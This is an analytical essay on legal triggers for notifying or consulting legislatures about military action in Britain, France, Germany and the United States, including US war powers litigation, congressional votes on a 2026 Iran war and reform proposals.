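For covert action, the exclusion of traditional military activities probably matters more than the best-known exception, which lets a president delay notice if he gives it in a "timely fashion". A president who delays notice must still write a finding and eventually explain himself. Even while defending Reagan, OLC maintained that the executive had consistently given prior notice and would rarely do otherwise. An operation classed as a traditional military activity needs neither a finding nor an explanation, and the intelligence committees may never learn that officials had to choose a category.

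For cyber operations, the 2018 law has the most effect, because it automatically gives that classification to secret military operations whose purpose is on its broad list. The risk ratings matter less, since they mostly determine whether the defence committees are told within 48 hours or at the next quarterly briefing.

The weak point in arms sales notification is the emergency waiver, though its effect is limited. Congress has not managed to block a sale even with the full waiting period, so it mainly loses the chance to bargain with the administration before the contract is signed.

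## Do the rules in Britain, France and Germany hold better?

Under the American laws, the executive usually decides whether its own operation triggers the duty to notify. Britain relies instead on a political convention, while France's constitution requires notification and a later vote. Germany requires parliament's consent in advance, and its constitutional court makes the final decision on which missions need it. The German rule has held best, but the court may not be the only reason, since Germany also fights less than the other two.

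### The British convention

No British statute requires the prime minister to tell Parliament that the country is going to war. Ministers commit troops under the royal prerogative, which they exercise in the Crown's name, as the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* explains. Parliament debated the Gulf War, Kosovo and Afghanistan only after the government had acted, according to *Mind the Gap*, a report on Parliament's role in such decisions.

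Tony Blair broke with this practice on 18 March 2003, when he asked the House of Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq beforehand and won by 412 votes to 149. He regarded the vote as "entirely symbolic", according to Wired-Gov's *‘Unconventional Practices’*, but later prime ministers promised to follow his example. In 2011 the government recorded the promise in the Cabinet Manual, its guide to Britain's constitutional arrangements. The Manual describes a convention that "before troops were committed the House of Commons should have an opportunity to debate", except "when there was an emergency and such action would not be appropriate".

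Under this wording MPs get a debate but no veto, which is less than people often assume. In practice governments held votes, though the vote on Libya in March 2011 came two days after the bombing began.

The convention looked strongest on 29 August 2013, eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus. David Cameron had recalled Parliament from its summer break to seek support for striking Syria. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and called off British involvement. Strong notes in *Does Parliament decide on war?* that no prime minister had lost a vote on military action since 1782, and admits that he thought at the time that a new constitutional rule had emerged. MPs then approved air strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015.

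Ministers had promised in 2011 to put the convention into law. In April 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, announced that they would not. In his statement, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2016), he limited the convention to "conflict decisions rather than routine deployments" and defended the emergency exception on the grounds that it left governments free to use their judgment.

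A Commons committee reached a similar conclusion in 2019. According to the UK Parliament website, it found the Cabinet Manual unclear and wanted the House to set out the rule in a resolution. It opposed a statute, partly because of "the unwelcome possibility of judicial review", as quoted by PoliticsHome, and partly because it feared legal action against members of the armed forces. That second worry is reasonable, but if courts cannot review the decision, ministers decide what counts as an emergency.

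### How British governments have used the exceptions

In April 2018, a week after another chemical attack in Syria, Theresa May joined American and French strikes without a vote. Parliament was again on holiday, and she did not recall it, arguing that the operation needed speed and secrecy. Cameron had faced much the same problem in 2013 and still held a debate, so urgency alone hardly explains her decision.

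Rishi Sunak did not seek a vote before Britain and the United States bombed the Houthis in January 2024 either. The Institute for Government notes that Parliament was not sitting on Friday 12 January, the day after the operation began. But Parliament was sitting on 22 January, when Britain carried out its second round of strikes, so that cannot explain why there was no vote beforehand. Three days later Lord True, the leader of the House of Lords, defended the government by quoting the Manual's exception and adding that there were occasions when a debate "might not be appropriate", as Parallel Parliament's *Military Interventions Overseas Debate* (2024) records. The exception also requires an emergency, and if it were enough for a debate to be inappropriate, ministers could use the exception to avoid any debate they did not want.

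Some other operations fall outside the convention, and MPs hear of others only afterwards. Fallon's statement excluded British personnel embedded in allied forces, because they serve under the host country's command. In July 2015 the Ministry of Defence had confirmed that such pilots had taken part in strikes over Syria, where the Commons had rejected intervention two years earlier. A month later a Royal Air Force drone killed a British member of the Islamic State in Syria, before MPs had approved any strikes there. Cameron told them about it in September and called it self-defence. Governments also have a policy of not commenting on special forces, so MPs may never learn of operations they could have debated.

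Each exclusion has a reason. A pilot on exchange should not need a separate vote, and publicity can get soldiers on a secret raid killed. But together the exclusions limit the convention mainly to large, announced operations by regular British units, and governments can increasingly fight without such operations.

The Iran war of 2026 added another way to avoid the rule. On 2 March Keir Starmer told MPs that British jets had already been shooting down Iranian drones for several days. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) also announced that American forces could use British bases for the "specific, limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. He had earlier refused to let them use the bases for the opening attacks.

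The government could have relied on the emergency exception. Starmer estimated that 300,000 British citizens were in the region, and a drone had struck the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus the previous night. But calling the action "defensive" helps a government more than calling it urgent, because an emergency only excuses it from a debate it would otherwise have to hold, while on the usual account of the convention a defensive operation never required one. The Independent cites a 2018 House of Commons Library briefing that suggests seeking prior approval for "offensive" action. The sentence in the Cabinet Manual does not distinguish between offensive and defensive action.

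Former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith was among those who asked why the air force would not itself bomb the launchers if doing so was defensive. Starmer avoided the question, according to The Irish Times' *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment* (2026). The notes to a Parliament Matters podcast episode called the convention "uncertain" and questioned whether the line between defensive and offensive action means much.

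It is also unclear whether lending a base to an ally counts as committing troops. A bill that Jeremy Corbyn introduced on 4 March would require parliamentary approval for lending bases too, according to Westminster Brief's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* (2026), but bills from individual MPs seldom become law. In June the government promised a new edition of the Cabinet Manual. Westminster Brief's *Cabinet Manual* (2026) reports that the government will consult committees of both houses on the draft.

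### Article 35 in France

The French constitution of 1958 originally required Parliament's authorisation only for a declaration of war. France has sent forces into many conflicts since then but has never declared war, so the rule was never used. The government acknowledged this in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

On 23 July 2008 Parliament amended Article 35 to cover the interventions abroad that French forces actually carry out. No later than three days after an intervention begins, the government must now inform Parliament of its decision to have the armed forces "intervene" abroad and state the objectives. Parliament may debate this information but not vote on it. If the intervention lasts more than four months, the government must ask Parliament to authorise its continuation. If the two houses disagree, the government can let the Assemblée nationale make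 the final decision. If Parliament is not in session when the four months end, it votes when the next session opens.

The French rule is better drafted than the War Powers Resolution in one respect. The four months run from the intervention, and the notice and the vote both depend on that word, so the government gains nothing by leaving a section number out of its letter. But four months is twice the American limit and longer than the Kosovo air war.

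Article 35 also does not define "intervention". According to a bill before the Assemblée nationale, the drafters wanted a word that did not depend on a declaration of war. La France insoumise, a left-wing opposition party, complains in an amendment that the government alone still decides the scope of the duty. Another proposed amendment would replace "intervention" with "external operation". That might not help much, because ministers decide which missions receive that label.

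According to the deputy Bousquet's *Question écrite n° 105743*, Parliament first voted under the new rule on 22 September 2008. That vote was on Afghanistan, where French troops had been since 2001. In January 2009 Parliament approved the continuation of missions in Chad, the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Kosovo and Lebanon, which had also begun before the amendment. Libya in July 2011 was the first new operation to go through the whole procedure. Votes followed on Mali in 2013, the Central African Republic again in 2014, and the strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2015, and Parliament approved the operations in all these votes.

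Parliament's single vote to continue an operation has no expiry date, which matters most in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. In August 2014 the French government merged Serval, its operation in Mali, and Épervier, a much older one in Chad, into a regional mission called Barkhane. A deputy protested in a question to the Assemblée nationale that there had been no debate in the following days and no request to continue after four months. The best defence is that Parliament had already approved the continuation of both earlier missions. But Barkhane covered a wider area, had a different purpose and lasted until 2022. The government avoided a new vote by merging two approved operations, much as American presidents have stretched the 2001 authorisation to cover new enemies.

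In *Amendement n° CL1494*, Mélenchon, Autain and colleagues proposed in 2018 a vote every four months and objected that France had struck Syria that April without Parliament's authorisation. Article 35 did not require authorisation, because the strikes lasted only one night. The government informed Parliament and held a debate two days later, which is all the article requires for a short operation, however violent.

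Some operations never reached Parliament under Article 35. The government acknowledged in July 2016 that French soldiers were working secretly in Libya, but only after three of them had died in a helicopter crash. La France insoumise, an opposition party, claims more broadly that the government does not respect the duty to inform. Nobody can fully check this claim because any missing notices would mostly concern secret missions. Parliament also has no obvious court to turn to. In 2000 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to review the decision to send forces to fight Yugoslavia.

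### The German court's test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 12 July 1994 that the government needs the "constitutive" approval of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, for any deployment of armed forces, and normally needs it in advance. "Constitutive" means that the deployment is unlawful without approval. The Bundestag can accept or reject the government's request but cannot alter it or order a deployment of its own. The requirement does not appear in the text of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, as Kutscha (2014) points out. The court derived it from the constitution's provisions on the armed forces and from German history since 1918.

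The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 set out the procedure. It defines a deployment as one where soldiers "are involved in armed operations" or can be expected to be. Planning and preparation do not count, nor does humanitarian aid if soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence and nobody expects fighting. For small, low-intensity missions, approval is automatic unless, within seven days, a parliamentary group or five per cent of members ask for a debate.

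The court defined the current trigger in a case about radar planes. Early in 2003, as an American invasion of Iraq approached, Turkey asked NATO for protection. NATO sent AWACS aircraft, which are unarmed but can detect attackers and direct fighters towards them. Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and strictly defensive, and saw no need for a vote. The liberal FDP group demanded one, but the Bundestag rejected its motion by 303 to 274.

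The FDP went to court and won. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) ruled that approval is necessary where there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. The mere possibility of fighting is not enough. The court set two conditions:

1. There must be tangible evidence that the deployment may lead to the use of armed force, judging by its purpose, the political and military circumstances, and the powers given to the troops.
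2. The involvement must be expected immediately. This includes cases where the plans and powers are already in place, so that only chance decides whether soldiers end up using force.

Carrying weapons with permission to use them is a sign that soldiers may have crossed the threshold, but having a right of self-defence on a non-military mission is not enough to cross it. Unarmed soldiers cross it if they direct fire or supply targeting information as part of an armed operation.

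The AWACS flights met the test. On 18 March 2003 NATO's commander requested rules that would let his forces attack aircraft entering Turkish airspace with clearly hostile intent, and surveillance went from eight or ten hours a day to round the clock. From then on, German involvement in fighting depended only on whether Iraq attacked. Iraq never attacked, but the court held that the Bundestag should have voted anyway.

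Several arguments that American lawyers have used about "hostilities" would fail this test. The judges held that it made no difference whether the deployment was defensive or whether others fired the weapons. They also held that the government's own forecast does not decide whether soldiers are involved in armed operations. Courts can fully review that question, and when in doubt the court reads the requirement in parliament's favour. Because involvement in armed operations is a constitutional concept, the Bundestag cannot bindingly narrow it by statute.

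### The evacuation from Libya

The court considered the emergency exception in a case about a rescue. On 26 February 2011, during the Libyan uprising, two German military planes collected 132 people, 22 of them German, from the desert town of Nafurah. Twenty soldiers with machine guns and assault rifles went along as protection, according to *Das Pegasusurteil* (2015), a paper by the soldiers' association Deutscher BundeswehrVerband. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before. Afterwards he refused the Greens' demand for a retrospective vote, saying first that the mission was humanitarian and then that nobody had expected fighting.

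The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) rejected both reasons. It held that a deployment can need approval even if its purpose is humanitarian and its military importance is small. The soldiers had flown into a civil war with orders to defend the evacuees and the aircraft by force, so the concrete expectation existed even though nobody fired.

Nevertheless, the Greens lost. In cases of "imminent danger" the government may send troops before the Bundestag votes, provided that it involves the Bundestag immediately and withdraws them if the Bundestag asks. The court held that a vote has no purpose if the mission ends before parliament could have decided. The government must still notify the whole Bundestag promptly, normally in writing, of why it acted, what happened and how the mission ended.

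This leaves a gap for short operations, but a narrower one than in France or the United States. The danger has to be real, and the court can fully review whether it was, based on what the government knew at the time. A government that had planned a one-night strike for weeks could not skip the vote just because the strike would be short.

The court has enforced notification duties too. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) found that the government had failed to inform the Bundestag fully and as early as possible about a draft plan for Operation Sophia, an EU naval mission in the Mediterranean. It also found that the government had not plausibly explained why a letter from the Turkish prime minister to the chancellor fell outside the duty. In effect, the German government has to explain why it is allowed to withhold a document, whereas members of the US Congress have to prove that a report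 was due.

### The three designs compared

| | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Political convention, recorded in the Cabinet Manual | Article 35 of the constitution | Court rulings on the Basic Law; the 2005 Act |
| Trigger | Troops are "committed" | An "intervention" abroad | A "deployment of armed forces" |
| Timing | Debate beforehand | Notice within three days, vote after four months | Vote beforehand |
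| Exceptions | Emergencies; embedded personnel; in practice special forces and "defensive" action | None in the text; in practice some secret missions | Imminent danger; preparation; aid missions with no fighting expected |
| Who settles disputes | Ministers, under pressure from MPs | The government | The Federal Constitutional Court |
| Record | Votes on Iraq, Libya and Syria, but none before the strikes of 2018 and 2024 | Votes on long operations up to 2015; no separate vote on Barkhane | Votes on large and small missions; a breach over the AWACS flights |

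### Why the German trigger is firmer

The AWACS case is the best evidence that the court matters. The chancellor did not want a vote in 2003, and the Bundestag's majority agreed with him. In Britain or France, the dispute would have ended there. But German law let a minority parliamentary group sue to defend the whole Bundestag's rights, even though the majority objected. American courts have mostly turned away members of Congress who tried something similar.

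However, the court did not help the Bundestag in time. It refused an interim order in March 2003 and ruled five years after the planes had returned. The Operation Sophia ruling took about seven years. Nobody was punished in either case. If the court has made governments follow the rules, it is because they expect to lose the next case.

In June 2026, German ministers accepted that they needed a parliamentary mandate even to help clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which the government had offered to do once the fighting with Iran was over. Cicero's *Die Bundeswehr demonstriert wieder ihre parlamentarische Lähmung* argued that they were reading the 1994 ruling too broadly, since it does not require the full approval process for every small support mission. That may be right about the 1994 ruling, but under the 2015 judgment even plainly minor deployments may need approval. The 2005 Act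 makes approval easier for such missions but does not remove the requirement.

Germany's smaller military role is a serious alternative explanation for why its rules seem to hold better. It stayed out of the bombing of Libya in 2011 and the strikes on Syria in 2018, and France and Britain were to lead the Hormuz mission, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wie die Bundeswehr die Straße von Hormus sichern will* reports. A government that seldom starts a fight has less need to make such decisions quickly or in secret. But this does not explain why Germany votes on missions that American lawyers would never call hostilities. In October 2026 the Bundestag renewed the mandates for German soldiers in the UN force in South Sudan and for up to 350 in the Red Sea, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeswehr-Einsätze im Roten Meer und Südsudan verlängert* (2026). The need for a vote may also help keep Germany's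 military role small, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Coalition politics explains less. Coalition partners may like a vote because it spreads the blame, and Cameron held three of his four votes on war while governing with the Liberal Democrats. But a coalition can also make a vote dangerous for the government. In November 2001 Schröder had to tie the vote on sending troops against al-Qaeda to a vote of confidence, which he survived with two votes to spare. Sixteen months later he decided that the AWACS flights needed no vote. *Abgeordnete zögern mit Bundeswehr-Mandat in Straße von Hormus* (2026) reports that members of the governing parties resisted an early vote on Hormuz in June 2026. Their reluctance could delay the mission, but the government did not respond by claiming that it could go ahead without them.

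Governments also plan missions to avoid needing a vote. *Bundeswehr in der Straße von Hormus*, in taz, explains that preparation needs no approval, so Germany could move a minehunter and a supply ship to the eastern Mediterranean without a vote. By 18 June about 140 German soldiers had passed through the Suez Canal, still without a mandate, according to ntv's *Deutsche Marine ist für möglichen Hormus-Einsatz im Roten Meer* (2026). This was lawful and spared the navy a late start, but it is more awkward for members to refuse a mission when the ships are already on their way. Germany's good record also partly reflects missions that planners gave fewer weapons or narrower orders to avoid a vote, and nobody can count these. Even so, having to change a mission to avoid a vote constrains a government more than only having to reinterpret a word.

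The court therefore best explains how much the German trigger covers, while Germany's limited role helps explain why governments have rarely contested it. France shows that constitutional text is not enough without someone to enforce it, though the French president also has far more freedom to use force than a German chancellor. No chancellor has yet wanted to run a long air campaign that the Bundestag would refuse to approve, which would be the hardest test of the German rule.

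## Why do courts and Congress rarely enforce a trigger, and what reforms have been proposed?

American judges have sometimes tested a president's war orders against a statute, much as Germany's constitutional court does. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had allowed the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports, but a navy captain following presidential orders had seized a ship sailing from one. The Supreme Court held that the orders did not excuse him. Ruhl finds that most such cases date from before 1866, when courts took up war powers questions, or after 1945, when they backed away from them.

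The plaintiffs have also changed. The 1804 claim came from people who had lost a ship, but most plaintiffs since 1973 have been members of Congress complaining of a missing report or vote.

### The cases since 1973

In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), 29 members of Congress argued that American military advisers in El Salvador were in hostilities and that Reagan should have reported under section 4(a)(1). Another 29 members asked to join the case on the president's side. The district court dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, by which judges leave an issue to the elected branches if the Constitution assigns it to them or if courts have no workable way to decide it. The judge accepted that a court could recognise a war like Vietnam as hostilities, but she thought Congress was better placed to investigate scattered incidents involving a few dozen advisers. Under this approach,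 a court can apply the trigger only when hardly anyone disputes that it has been met.

In *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987), more than a hundred House members asked for a similar ruling on the Persian Gulf. The district court again found a political question. It also declined to act because the plaintiffs' dispute was really with fellow legislators, who had not passed any of the bills on the subject.

The ruling in *Dellums v. Bush* (1990) was more favorable to Congress, although the plaintiffs lost. Fifty-four members sought an order stopping President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without Congress's consent. They relied on the Constitution's declare-war clause, so the court did not have to interpret "hostilities". The judge rejected the government's claim that only the executive could decide whether an attack by several hundred thousand troops would be a war. He dismissed the case as unripe,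 meaning the dispute had not developed far enough for a court to settle. Bush had not clearly committed himself to attack, and only about a tenth of Congress had sued, whereas the judge would have wanted a majority.

In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), 31 House members sued over the Kosovo air war and lost for lack of standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury that a court can remedy. The appeals court held that they had lost the argument in Congress, which could have forbidden the war, refused to fund it or impeached the president. One of the three judges added that the threshold in the War Powers Resolution was too imprecise for courts to apply. Another disagreed and thought judges could decide whether American forces were in hostilities. The lack of a definition of hostilities therefore helps the executive by giving the president's lawyers room to argue and judges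 a reason not to hear the case.

In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), a soldier also failed to get a court to enforce the 60-day limit. Captain Nathan Smith, an army intelligence officer serving in Kuwait, supported the war against the Islamic State but argued that it had passed the limit, so his orders conflicted with his oath to the Constitution. The district court held that he had no standing, because following the orders would not expose him to punishment, and that the case also raised a political question. An appeals court vacated the decision in 2018 because the case had become moot.

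These rulings leave members of Congress very little room to sue. A minority cannot sue merely because it lost a vote, and the courts expect a majority to use its votes instead. That would be reasonable if a simple majority could stop a war, but since 1983 it has usually taken two-thirds.

The remaining way to get a war powers case heard is to show what judges call a constitutional impasse between Congress and the president. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a treaty dispute, Justice Powell thought the courts should wait until Congress as a body had opposed the president. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, infers that a resolution passed by both chambers could make judges more willing to hear such a case, even if the resolution lacks the force of law.

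A lawsuit over the Iran war may test this. On 24 September 2026 NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. The group did not at first ask for an order to stop the fighting, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. Like the plaintiffs in *Dellums*, it relies on the Constitution, and its president said the only question was "Is this a war?" Eight Iranian civilians who had lost relatives joined the case in November, and the lawyers have asked for a ruling without a trial, as reported in Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*.

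A father whose daughter died in the bombing of her school has a far more concrete injury than a legislator who lost a vote. But the government can reply that the Supreme Court has denied constitutional rights to foreign citizens abroad. The political question doctrine would still be an obstacle to his suit.

A suit by the House itself would come closer to what the judge in *Dellums* wanted. Democratic Representative Gregory Meeks filed a resolution in July that would require the Speaker to sue, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, showed no interest. He told a reporter in September that he had "nothing to do with the prosecution of the war", according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*.

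### *Chadha* and the veto

Congress wrote section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution so that simple majorities in both chambers could order forces out by concurrent resolution, without the president's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, put that power in doubt. The attorney general had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, and the House alone had voted to reverse that decision, as a statute allowed. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the statute, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties, including those of officials, only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president.

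No court has applied *Chadha* to section 5(c). According to The Nation, the legal scholar Michael Glennon points out that the immigration law in that case delegated a power and reserved a right to take it back, whereas the War Powers Resolution delegates nothing to the president. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, likewise calls section 5(c) a legally binding mechanism that people confuse with ordinary concurrent resolutions. The difference is real, but an order to bring forces home still changes an official's legal duties, and the Court said such changes require presentment to the president. Justice White, who dissented in *Chadha*, listed section 5(c) among the provisions that the ruling threatened. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* favours a narrower reading of the case but doubts that the present Court would adopt it soon.

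Congress responded in 1983 with a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions, which go to the president and become law if he signs them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the procedure applies only in the Senate. Opponents of a war can therefore force votes on joint resolutions in the Senate and on concurrent resolutions in the House, so the two chambers often vote on different measures.

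The president can veto a joint resolution, and Trump did so twice in his first term. The 2019 resolution on American support for the war in Yemen passed by 54 to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House, but the Senate then voted only 53 to 45 to override his veto, short of the required two-thirds. In 2020, after the killing of Soleimani, both chambers voted to bar unauthorised hostilities against Iran. Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate's 49 to 44 vote to override also fell short. If every member votes, a president needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to continue a war that majorities in both chambers oppose.

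Those votes still had some effect. Anderson recalls that the coalition against the Yemen war later added limits on certain activities to the annual defence bills, and that Trump had to accept the limits because he needed the rest of those bills.

### The votes on Iran in 2026

By late November the Senate had voted 15 times on measures to restrain the war with Iran, and the House six times. The table lists all the House votes and the more important Senate ones. The tallies up to May come from Bomboy's *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026), Legilist's *SJRES 123* (2026), NTD's *House Votes Down Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026), States Newsroom's *US House approves measure to restrain Trump action in Iran*, and Anderson.

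| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47–53 | Failed |
| 5 March | House | 212–219 | Failed |
| 15 April | Senate | 47–52 | Failed |
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Failed |
| May | House | 212–212 | Failed on a tie |
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Joint resolution released from committee |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Passed H. Con. Res. 86 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted H. Con. Res. 86 |
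| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Passed a new resolution |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | Failed |
| 15 September | House | 220–204 | Passed H. Con. Res. 93 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected H. Con. Res. 93 |

The measure that passed both chambers in June was a concurrent resolution, so it would not go to the president, although Jewish Insider's *House passes war powers resolution to block military action against Iran* (2026) suggested that Trump could veto it. It was the first that both chambers had passed under section 5(c). The House had passed three before, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and all three stalled in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to Anderson, two of them apparently stalled because their text used a verb other than "remove", the word used in section 5(c) and in the 2026 resolution.

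U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) directs Trump to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran unless Congress explicitly authorises them. It exempts forces needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack, if he observes the 60-day limit. Meeks called the resolution binding, while Rubio and other officials called such resolutions unconstitutional, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026).

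The White House also had an argument that did not depend on *Chadha*. AFP's *US Congress Passes Symbolic Iran War Rebuke To Trump* (2026) reports that the administration repeated its claim that the war had ended with the April ceasefire. If so, there were no hostilities from which to remove forces. Congress had avoided the president's veto, but its measure still depended on the meaning of "hostilities", which executive branch lawyers had spent fifty years narrowing.

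Under *Chadha*, the resolution probably did not require Trump to withdraw. It may still matter legally, because the executive bases much of its claim to use force on a history of Congress not objecting. The executive has cited non-binding resolutions as evidence of Congress's support, so Anderson argues that a resolution opposing a war should count too. Just Security goes further and places Trump at the "lowest ebb" of his power, Justice Jackson's phrase in the 1952 steel seizure case for a president who acts against the will of Congress.

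Later votes weakened the message. The day after the Senate adopted the resolution, Trump berated Republican senators at a lunch, and several changed their votes on a separate measure, according to AP's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war*. The joint resolution released from committee in May then stalled, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Unlike the resolution the Senate adopted, whose legal force is doubtful, it would have become law with Trump's signature.

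In July, with the bombing under way again, the House passed another resolution and the Senate blocked a similar one within hours. Four Republican senators did not vote (Zengerle, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). On 24 September a Senate measure fell one vote short of a tie, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina joining three other Republicans in support (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026). A government lawyer could cite these Senate defeats as a sign that Congress no longer objected. Congress does not cancel its first order by refusing to issue a second, but a judge looking for a clear impasse might hesitate.

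The elections of 3 November went badly for Republicans, and voters named the war among their main concerns. Sixteen days later the Senate rejected the House's September resolution anyway. Tillis switched sides because, he told CBS News, the resolution did not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress", which he had already made. Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* reports that Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted yes in June, voted no, as he had in September. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued that the current operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). The War Powers Resolution does not define hostilities, so senators as well as presidents can use the missing definition as an excuse.

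The president's veto will remain the main obstacle in the new Congress. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. A House majority can still authorise a lawsuit without the president's consent, and Congress can refuse to fund the war.

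### Why silence is often cheaper

Since neither the courts nor Congress is likely to act, a president risks little by not acknowledging a trigger. We can describe his choice with a simple model. Let *C* be the disadvantage to him of reporting, *p* the chance that someone with authority establishes that he should have reported, and *F* the penalty if they do. If he considers only these factors, he reports when *p* × *F* is greater than *C*. All the numbers below are invented.

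| What the president could tell Congress | Chance *p* | Penalty *F* | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting *C* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a bombing campaign has begun | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 2 | Reports |
| That advisers are on a small mission abroad | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | Stays silent |
| That the bombing falls under section 4(a)(1) | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 20 | Leaves it out |

These choices roughly match the record since 1973. Presidents lose the most by naming the trigger, because they give up the argument that the deadline does not apply. A finding against them is unlikely because courts decline to make one and members of Congress lack the facts.

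The model also helps compare remedies. In the third row, raising the penalty from 40 to 100 increases the expected penalty for silence only to 5. A clearer definition that raised the chance of a finding to 0.4 would increase it to 16 if the penalty stayed at 40, which is still below 20. With both changes, the expected penalty is 40, and the president is better off naming the trigger. Other numbers would give different results, but a heavy penalty has little effect if nobody can establish the breach.

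The model leaves out officials who follow the law because it is the law, and OLC's acceptance of the reporting duty suggests that this motive matters. It also holds *p* fixed, although the president can lower *p* by classifying information or adopting a narrower definition.

### The Bergdahl exchange

A clearly worded trigger can make it almost certain that a violation will be found. On 31 May 2014 the Obama administration sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban's allies had held for nearly five years. A defence law required the secretary of defense to notify several committees at least 30 days before any such transfer. The committees received notice between 31 May and 2 June.

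The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, needed little more than those dates to find, in August 2014, that the Pentagon had broken the law. An appropriations act barred spending on transfers that did not follow the notice rule, so the department had also spent at least $988,400 that it did not legally have. That violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided.

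The administration answered that a month's notice would have endangered Bergdahl's life, and that Congress either could not have meant the rule to apply in such a case or could not constitutionally apply it. The auditors declined to judge the constitutional point. The first argument deserves sympathy, since a leak might have ended the deal, but it only explains why the administration broke the rule.

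In the model's terms, *p* was close to 1, but the penalty was an embarrassing report and a House vote of condemnation, and nobody was prosecuted. The administration still judged a month of silence less damaging than giving notice. Congress could at least argue about whether the breach was justified rather than whether it had occurred.

### The case for the presidents and for the clock

Presidents resist for constitutional and practical reasons as well as convenience. Ruhl recounts that James Madison had the power to "make" war changed to the power to "declare" it at the Constitutional Convention, so that a president could repel sudden attacks. In *Durand v. Hollins* (1860), a federal court in New York held that a president could also use force in response to an attack on Americans or their property abroad. Executive lawyers agree with Nixon that a statute cannot take such powers away, and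 add that two centuries of military action without Congress's approval have confirmed broader powers. Nixon's objection to a deadline that takes effect if Congress does nothing also has some merit, because a divided Congress might fail to approve even a necessary operation.

These objections are strongest for rescues and for the first days after an attack. They do less to justify a bombing campaign in its third month, and OLC itself accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose the 60-day limit. In 2026 the White House made a more practical objection, that a vote for withdrawal would weaken its position in talks with Iran. This objection is plausible, but it would apply to almost any limit on a war that ends in negotiation.

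The 60-day deadline may also influence votes more than the lack of enforcement suggests. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican who voted for the June resolution, gave the expired deadline as his reason, saying "We're past the 60 days". Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, said the same and had drafted a limited authorisation for the war. Anderson lists the missed deadline among the causes of the shift, alongside the war's unpopularity and the defeat of several sitting Republicans by Trump-backed challengers. Nobody can say how much of the shift the deadline explains, because only a handful of members changed position, but they were enough to change the result in a House that had split 212 to 212.

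The effect on military planning is harder to show. Trump wrote to Congress on the 60th day, which suggests that his staff were watching the date. Many operations end within days, but most probably would have anyway. There is no record of operations that a president shortened or never began because of the 60-day limit.

### Proposals for reform

The National War Powers Commission, led by former secretaries of state James Baker and Warren Christopher, proposed in 2008 to replace the War Powers Resolution. The proposed law's trigger was a "significant armed conflict", meaning combat operations that last, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. The president would have to consult a committee of congressional leaders before ordering forces into such a conflict, or within three days of its start if secrecy required the delay. Congress would have to vote on approval within 30 days.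 If Congress voted no, any member could propose a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto.

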